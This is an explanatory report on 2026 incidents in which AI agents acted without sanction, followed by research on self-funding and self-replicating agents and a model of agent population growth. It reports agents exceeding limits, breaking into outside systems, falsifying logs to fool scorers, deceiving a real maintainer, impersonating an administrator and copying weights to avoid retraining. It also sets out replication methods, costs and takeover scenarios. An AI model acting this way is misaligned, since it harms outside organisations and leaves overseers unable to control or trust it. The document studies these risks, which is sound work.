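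Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism toward peers. That may be too generous in many cases, because an agent that thinks it has already failed gives up very little. Agents with something to lose are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. The agent that first proposed rigging submissions to learn about the scorer prepared to rig its own, estimated the risk to its score, and removed the rigging minutes before submitting. But many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and there was little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

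Training probably explains part of this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to harm an outside company. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. *Agents of Chaos* found the same weakness when strangers, rather than other agents, gave orders to agents they didn't own.

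### The reasons in their reasoning

Current models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before acting. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the chains of thought of 100 agents and classify their reasons for joining the attack. These agents joined on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most agents did. An agent could have more than one reason.

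| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or fill a role | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents that joined the attack were still trying to pass the test. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, so the talk of a "swarm" and a "collective" in the most memorable quotations reflects a minority motive, at least at the moment of joining. Often the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help, but they hoped to find something useful and share it.

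Many of the agents recognized that they were exceeding their limits. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the task, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. OpenAI quotes a few that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". In another case, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a dataset from a hacked system, and another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

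The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all of which looked like small experiments. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but hardly ever about hiding from people.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which had small gaps, covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The findings about motives are less reliable. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for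 some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it lied. Findings that something didn't happen, such as subtle record-tampering, are the least reliable, because this method would be most likely to miss subtle tampering.

OpenAI had some control over the report too. It could remove any non-public information, and it let the investigators quote no more than thirty excerpts from chains of thought. They state that, apart from this limit, the report discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth around $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI did not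 cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training, for which the main evidence is OpenAI's own account.

### How it ended and what OpenAI changed

The attack was at its height when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 UTC on July 12. Nobody had defeated them. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Agents then turned to OpenAI's research systems and eventually gained full control of a computing cluster there. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity with the break-in that Hugging Face had already announced.

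By then it had missed several chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using another improvised board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the shared software service. The repair happened to erase the board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed or what it meant. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day.

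OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by July 25 and locked up its weights. It also isolated its test systems more strictly and further restricted their internet access. Software must now monitor the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its training so that agents earn rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and learn to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

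OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in view, and the next one may look different. The alert on June 27 worked, but an alert's usefulness also depends on how people respond to it.

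Shutting down one model doesn't necessarily end such an episode, either. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### The other incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, attempted by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The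 maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not independent, so this is not a general failure rate. One agent publicly posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

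AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so they didn't escape from anything. It had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told to leave real people alone, so nobody told them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible, but AISI notes that agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It is unclear when the agents recognized that the people they were deceiving were real, and to what extent they thought the situation was part of the exercise.

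Earlier in the year, another group of agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Reuters reported that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names that the agents chose. The messages, in which the agents traded answers to test questions and discussed ways around their restrictions, identified them as OpenAI's.

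A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison shows that the agents began posting on May 24 and that a human moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages on June 2. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they detected that the moderator was deleting pages, they started making backup copies. According to the researchers' report, which the technology writer Glyn Moody quotes in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), some agents also posted under a name made to look like an administrator's, for reasons nobody has worked out.

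OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. The delay still drew criticism. According to Fortune (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the affair proved that requirements for AI companies should be mandatory. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used similarly.

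A smaller case occurred in Australia. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on June 18 an OpenAI agent got past the protections of a government statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines for an internal exercise. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had accessed both public and non-public data, but described the data as "non-sensitive". The agent did not reach anyone's medical records, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

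This agent only had to look up some statistics, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face and AISI incidents were taking hacking tests and could be said to have hacked the wrong target.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it on September 10 by emailing an agency's general inbox, according to *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026). It apologized on September 29. Siew also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents had "meddled" with US government websites, which OpenAI called unexpected and concerning behavior but not a security breach. Anthropic also disclosed on July 30 that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organizations after a test gave them internet access by mistake, according to Sibenco.

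### Whether these agents went rogue

Moody objects to the word "rogue", which he calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues. An expert quoted by Scimex gives a fuller version of the same objection. Talk of this kind suggests that the system developed a mind or a motive of its own, when in fact it had a difficult task, fewer restrictions than usual and a great deal of freedom. The expert considered the incident very serious and blamed weak safeguards around a capable system. Moody isn't complacent about the incidents either, and he finds the impersonation on the German wiki worrying. (He does describe AISI's agents as having evaded containment, which AISI expressly denies.)

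This view explains much of what happened. Impossible tasks produced most of the discussion on the Hugging Face board, and people overlooked or dismissed the early warnings. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's usual settings suggests that the same model can behave very differently in a better-designed setup. The agents' stated reasons also fit, since nearly all the agents were trying to pass a test. A group with its own agenda probably wouldn't have spent days on a nonexistent check when it already had the answers.

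Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the attack as a major warning and possibly the last one this clear. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra compared it with the typical cheating publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its own code passed. In the attack, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra felt that, compared with those earlier cases, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

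The argument behind this is that another jump of similar size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of themselves run secretly on an AI company's own computers. The copies could interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit each newer model. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might come to control how it built its next systems, at a time when governments and armies also depended on those systems. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of setting up a rogue deployment, though not necessarily to take over, by about the end of February 2027.

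Cotra's reading better explains how the agents used their freedom. Weak safeguards explain why nothing stopped them, but not why so many recognized a limit and crossed it, or why some gave up their own runs when other agents asked. They also don't explain why AISI's agents deceived people in runs where the intended solution was available. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, draws a similar lesson from the German wiki. He expects more capable agents to keep finding their own channels, which would make it easier for them to form groups and develop goals that nobody gave them.

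The weakest part of Cotra's argument is the move from fooling a scorer to hiding from people. "More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. The agents hardly ever reasoned about deceiving humans, and a secret deployment would require them to do so for months. Cotra answers that they could easily have done it if human inspectors had been their obstacle, and that the methods they developed altered the same records a human would read. This seems right, but it implies that the deception depended on the task, as Moody's side would expect. A score stops mattering to an agent when its run ends, while a secret deployment requires a goal that survives from one agent to the next. The closest example in the Hugging Face records is the agent that passed its notes to a successor with the same task, but that successor was still trying to beat ExploitGym.

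"Unsanctioned" is a safer word than "rogue" for what happened in 2026. "Rogue" implies either a motive, for which there is little evidence, or the catastrophic potential that Bengio claims, which these incidents make somewhat more plausible but don't establish. If the trouble was mostly impossible tasks and missing safeguards, incidents should become rarer as companies fix these problems. But if Cotra is right, later agents may leave fewer traces, and a year with few reported incidents could mean either that the safeguards were working or that the agents had become better at hiding. Outsiders could only find out which by examining the companies' internal records.

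## Agents that pay for themselves and copy themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and many of them stopped at once when some outside process ended their runs. To survive such a shutdown, an agent would have to depend less on any one company. People often confuse three relevant abilities. An agent can continue to run for as long as somebody keeps its computer on and its accounts open, as an OpenClaw agent on a spare laptop does. A self-sustaining agent also obtains the money and computing power it needs to run. An agent that can replicate sets up another working copy of itself, which can then do the same.

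An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. An agent with plenty of money still stops when the company that rents it a server closes the account, and one that copies itself onto other people's machines may not need money.

### Conditions for a self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines all three abilities in one definition. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation and sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources. The agent must meet four conditions: it works without real-time oversight, it obtains enough money or computing power to continue without a fixed human sponsor, it can move or copy itself between computer systems so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it can change its own methods and tools when circumstances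 change.

They expect agents to get there in four levels. Today's agents are at level 1, where a sponsor pays the bills and can end everything by turning off the process. A level 2 agent pays its own way, a level 3 agent also replicates, and a level 4 agent also modifies itself. Level 2 begins when expected revenue covers costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs cover running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

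An agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account, but it could use a cryptocurrency wallet, which belongs in practice to whoever holds the key. Some sellers of computing power and model access already accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues therefore consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, while granting that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, they note, leading agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. (Models have improved a lot since.)

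They answer that an agent needn't be good at everything or earn all the time, as long as some narrow line of work pays. That seems right, although server rent is due even when there is no work, so an agent with irregular income would need savings. The order of the levels is more doubtful, because an agent that takes over other people's computers can replicate without earning anything first, and agents have made more progress in tests of replication than in attempts to earn a living.

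### Agents in charge of shops

The best evidence on whether agents can earn money comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that puts agents in charge of small businesses. One of its first was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, run by a modified version of Claude called Claudius. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money, that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

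Andon Labs then took a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, a $100,000 budget. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Its choices included the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The rent is $7,500 a month. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the store lost around $13,000 in its early weeks and that, by Luna's accounting, the store needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. By September, $60,000 of the budget was left. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

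A café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April 2026 with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) relays an Associated Press report that Mona competently arranged electricity, internet, job advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought old orders had dropped out of the text the model could process. In about four weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable by November. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

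The bills for the models are a better guide than the losses to whether an agent can pay for itself, because a shop that loses money on high rent might still earn enough to pay for the agent that runs it. Luna's sales would not have covered the cost of its model even if the rent, staff and stock had been free, and on many days the same was true of Mona's.

Andon Labs' founder, Lukas Petersson, is more positive. He told Fortune (2026) in June that agents now hire staff, manage supply chains and pass labor inspections with no human decision-maker, and he doubted that humans could do much better. But one of Luna's clerks told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist. Luna would remain at level 1 even if it made a profit, because Andon Labs holds the lease and supplied the corporate card.

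Shops may be a bad test of whether software can support itself, because an agent that sells code or writing online has no rent or wages to pay and doesn't need customers to walk in. These experiments also cover only honest business. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told to maximize revenue might discover that fraud or spam earns more, and they expect safety training to make this less likely but not rule it out.

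### What one copy costs to run

The cost of running a model depends mostly on its size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists cloud rental prices from May 2026 for the hardware that runs two open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The smaller model runs on one A100, an older Nvidia chip for AI, and the larger on two of the newer H100s.

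The last row of the table is an estimate for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), about the size of Kimi K2. The larger Qwen model has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes, so a trillion parameters would take up nearly 1,000 gigabytes. Holding them would require at least thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s, more than the eight that a server usually has.

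| Model | Hardware | Price per hour | Cost per month | Revenue needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 | $24–48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 | $120–192 |
| A trillion-parameter model | Sixteen H100s | $40–64 | $29,200–46,720 | $960–1,536 |

Running a fairly large open-weight model costs around $4,000 to $6,000 a month, so an agent that uses one has to earn up to $200 a day to cover the server, before paying for tools, fees and failed jobs. Running a copy of one of the very largest models costs about eight times as much, although compressing the weights might halve that. These prices are for a whole server, which can run many instances at once, so ten instances could split the bill if they found enough paid work for all of them.

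An agent could also buy access to a model from a provider instead of renting the hardware. Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese company MiniMax's figure of about a dollar an hour, which comes to about $730 a month. But the agent would then depend on a provider that could cut it off, which a self-sovereign agent is meant to avoid.

Known earnings fall on both sides of these costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. An A100 costs $168 to $336 a week, so this might just have covered a week of running the smallest model in the table. In 2025 the BBC described Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, as a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would rent two H100s for at least fourteen years. But Qu and colleagues observe that most such agents depend on a single source of income,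 usually the launch of a joke cryptocurrency. Such a windfall depends on the attention of speculators, so a thousand copies of the same agent couldn't all expect one.

### The four parts of replication

To replicate, an agent has to get a model's weights and a computer powerful enough to run them, then install and start the model with its scaffold. The new copy has to be able to repeat the process.

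The weights are the main obstacle to self-copying for an agent that runs on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, because they stay on the company's servers and the agent only exchanges text with those servers. The agent can copy its scaffold and notes to another machine. But *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the copy still depends on the company's servers and stops when the company turns them off.

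Openly downloadable weights remove this obstacle. An agent can download them from a public website as easily as a person can, and the developer can't recall them afterward. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, agents that could have copied the weights from their own machine downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, although no one had suggested it. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safety training by training it further.

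Copying a model's file is also much easier than having the model train its own successor. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested such training on one of the smallest pretrained language models. Even at that size, it took billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and days of computing, and the successor acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now.

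Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy, which costs less than $10 in computing on two rented H100s. Almost all of a copy's cost therefore comes from keeping it running, and an agent that pays for itself could afford to make copies much sooner than it could afford to maintain them.

It is less clear whether anyone would notice an agent copying itself. Hintze expects secret copies to be easy to detect because current models are so large. Air and colleagues are less confident, since AI companies move huge files and run busy servers all day. They also cite a median of ten days for an organization to discover an intrusion.

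### From instructed copying to unrequested copying

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, published the first of the main tests in March 2025. They built 32 AI systems, each combining a different open-weight model with the same scaffold, and told each to create a running copy of itself on a separate virtual machine. Each system had ten attempts. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of attempts. One model with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its attempts.

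The researchers gave the agent the two things that would be hardest to get in practice: valid login details for a second machine with a suitable chip, and its own weights, stored in a clearly named folder next to scripts for starting them. The agent still had to work out the procedure and notice that the list of required software was incomplete. An attempt succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Pan and colleagues argue that such a copy could replicate in turn. This is plausible because the copy was the same system, but the test did not require copies to demonstrate it.

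RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released the following month, instead split replication into separate skills. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing a model on new computers, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. Separate tasks show where an agent is weak, but they let it start each one afresh, whereas in a real attempt a failure at any point would leave the agent without a copy.

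Both of these projects measured whether agents could replicate when asked, while *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would do so without being asked. Each agent ran on a cluster of computers as an online service that it also managed. In the first setting, requests overloaded the service, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Adding copies of itself was the sensible solution, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often agents made more copies than the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem in all ten trials, making two new copies each time. Qwen2.5-72B also solved it every time, but it made 66 copies in total and exceeded the requirement in every trial.

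Zhang and colleagues then forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, according to their results, although they write that the Claude models complied perfectly. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of one run in ten. They interpret this rise as a concerning tendency to disregard limits when survival is at stake.

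In the second setting, an automated process kept removing copies of the service while the agent had instructions to keep it available. Adding copies to that service helped only briefly, so the agent had to set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of trials, and most models never did. Eleven of the 21 models and model settings made more copies than necessary in at least some trials, which fits the headline claim that over half of agents tend toward "uncontrolled self-replication".

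That phrase makes what happened sound more dramatic than it was. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, could start a copy with one command from a ready-made package, and had instructions that made it reasonable to start more. For closed models, the copies were programs that contacted the company's servers, where the model weights stayed. A nervous human administrator might also have started nine copies when three were enough. The results are a good reason to set a hard limit on how many copies an agent can start, but weak evidence that agents try to escape.

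*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a broader risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes the second setting again. This version shares several authors and nearly all its figures with Zhang and colleagues' paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most excessive, making 90 copies over ten trials, but it set up a separate service in only two of them.

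Qwen3-32B's results with and without step-by-step reasoning are swapped between the two papers. The February version appears to be correct. Zhang and colleagues' risk score is the replication rate multiplied by the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one of which is the over-copying rate. They give the model a score of 0.85 and an over-copying rate of 40% without reasoning, but that rate can't produce a score above 0.70. Swapping the rows makes the scores consistent with the rates, and the model then over-copied less often when it reasoned first (40% of trials against 70%).

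### Copying onto a machine the agent doesn't control

In tests published in May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research removed the biggest advantage that Pan and colleagues had given their agents, a login for the second machine. The agent had to break in, transfer the weights and scaffold, and start a model that answered requests. The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure skill rather than replication in the strict sense.

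| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

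Air and colleagues emphasize the rates that exclude runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for open-weight models, because someone who wanted a replicating agent could train them not to refuse. For closed models, the rates over all runs are closer to what an ordinary customer could get them to do. By either measure, the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took only nine months, and stronger models have come out since.

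They also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. Copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded against a second machine in 9% of runs and against a third in 6%, again without refusals. Multiplying the rates for all three machines gives about a one in a thousand chance that every step succeeds on the first attempt. But an agent can try again after a failure, so low rates would slow its spread more than prevent it. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed on the original instructions and started the next attack, and no person intervened after the first prompt. Air and colleagues describe one such chain and give no success rate.

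These were very easy targets. Each machine had one deliberate weakness and no further defenses, and held login details that real websites rarely expose. The agents knew which machine to attack, and it always had the right chips and enough storage. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck, because few public-facing servers have suitable chips. Even with these advantages, the larger Qwen model gained full control of the first machine in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Most failures came after the break-in, often when one agent handed the copying to a subagent, and better scaffolds might fix that fairly quickly.

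No agent in these tests paid for its copies, and the tests do not establish that agents would replicate on their own initiative. According to Air and colleagues, success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Attempts have occurred in more contrived conditions. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

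Air and colleagues expect training on longer tasks to make such behavior more common, because an agent is more likely to finish a long job if nobody shuts it down. That remains a prediction, but a person who wants a replicating agent doesn't need such training, since an instruction was enough in nearly all of these tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made replication a lower priority in their safety policies. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from the list of capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a category that doesn't delay releases. This may be defensible for closed models, as long as the companies can keep the model weights from being stolen. The changes don't affect open-weight models, which are the ones that can already copy themselves.

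## When a population of agents grows or shrinks

Even if an agent can copy itself, its population will die out if people shut the copies down faster than new ones appear. Replication tests measure whether one agent can make a copy, but not how long the copies would last or whether a hundred agents working together would succeed where one fails.

### Why tests of a few agents can mislead

A group of agents can do harm that would be hard to spot in any one member. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each piece looked harmless, so Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign. Anderson also found very few tests of groups in the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models.

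Messages between agents add another risk. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to planted instructions in a simulated marketplace. But Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger network in which single malicious messages spread and even models like GPT-5 struggled. The two tests differed in more than size, so we can't tell from them whether the number of agents made the difference.

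Other group failures happen because the agents are so alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and it accepted 117.

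More agents can also get less done. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that using a team instead of one agent changed performance by anything from +81% on financial analysis to −70% on planning tasks whose steps had to follow in order. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found steadier gains when groups had six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc from scratch. One agent's program passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9% and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%. The results differ partly because the first study divided a fixed amount of computing among the agents, whereas each agent added in the second brought more computing with it. A population that spreads to new computers is more like the pandoc groups.

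### The population threshold

In *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Crawley and Tanaka present a mathematical model of agents that obtain computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. The model counts active units, which are running AI systems that can help add more units. A copied file doesn't count until it runs, and a controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Recruiting an agent that is already running also counts as adding a unit. The group behind the Hugging Face attack grew this way.

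| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of active units |
| τ | Average length of a round, the time one attempt to add units takes |
| q | Chance that one unit's attempt succeeds when it works alone |
| p(N) | Chance that a joint attempt by N units succeeds |
| κ | Average number of units added after a success, per unit that took part |
| μ | Fraction of existing units lost in each round |

If the agents work alone, qN of them succeed in an average round and each success adds κ units. The population gains κqN and loses μN:

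τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if the success rate q is greater than the critical value μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. The population's size affects how fast it grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens, so below the critical value a population of a million agents shrinks just as a population of ten would.

If the agents collaborate, all N work on one attempt, such as getting into a large computing cluster, and a success lets each of them add κ units:

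τ · dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

Now the direction can depend on N, because a larger group is more likely to succeed. Ecologists have a name for this, the strong Allee effect. In 1932 Warder Clyde Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A population has a strong Allee effect if it shrinks below some critical size and grows above it. (In the weak version, larger groups do better but small ones still grow.)

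To find the critical size, one needs a formula for p(N). Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by the number of options, B. They assume that each extra step also resolves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far, and that N agents do N times the useful work of one. The chance of failure then falls as a power of N:

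1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a group of size N₀, and β is the "collaboration gain". With ten options at each step, and each extra step resolving about a fifth of the remaining failures, β is 0.1. Doubling the group then cuts its chance of failure by about 7%. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

For example, suppose ten agents succeed 5% of the time, β is 0.1, κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so μ/κ is 0.2. The threshold is 10 × (0.95/0.80)^10, or about 56 agents.

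| Agents | Chance of success | Average additions per round | Average losses per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 56 | 20% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 25% | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 200 | 100 |

The thousand agents are individually no more capable than the ten. If they worked alone, each with a 5% chance, they would add 25 agents a round and lose 100.

These averages are slightly too favorable to the agents, because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. At 56 agents, the population grows by 40% in one round out of five and shrinks by 10% in each of the other four, which leaves it 8% smaller after five typical rounds. The population would need to be about 90 to hold steady in a typical run.

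The threshold is very sensitive to β. Zhan and colleagues' pandoc results imply a β of about 0.056, which would raise the threshold in the example from 56 agents to about 215. The pandoc gains also slowed as the group grew, with an implied β of 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 beyond that. Crawley and Tanaka also estimated β from OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents that had to exploit known software flaws. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did, and would put the threshold between about 120 and 9,700 agents. Each of their estimates rests on three data points, and none of these tests asked agents to add more agents.

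### How the threshold depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. They state most of their assumptions, including the two that matter most to defenders: agents disappear at a constant rate, and new computers never become scarce.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of losses to additions, so doubling μ has the same effect as halving κ. Either change raises the threshold in the example from 56 agents to about 990. If μ is at least as large as κ, the population can't grow at any size.

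Real defenders would probably also respond to a growing population, since a thousand agents leave more traces than ten. The paper mentions this but doesn't work it out. If every extra hundred agents raised the loss rate per round by one percentage point, the threshold in the example would rise only to about 66, but growth would stop at around 1,000 agents. If they raised it by five points, the population would shrink at every size. However, agents could warn one another and lose a smaller share of their members as they multiplied, which would lower the threshold.

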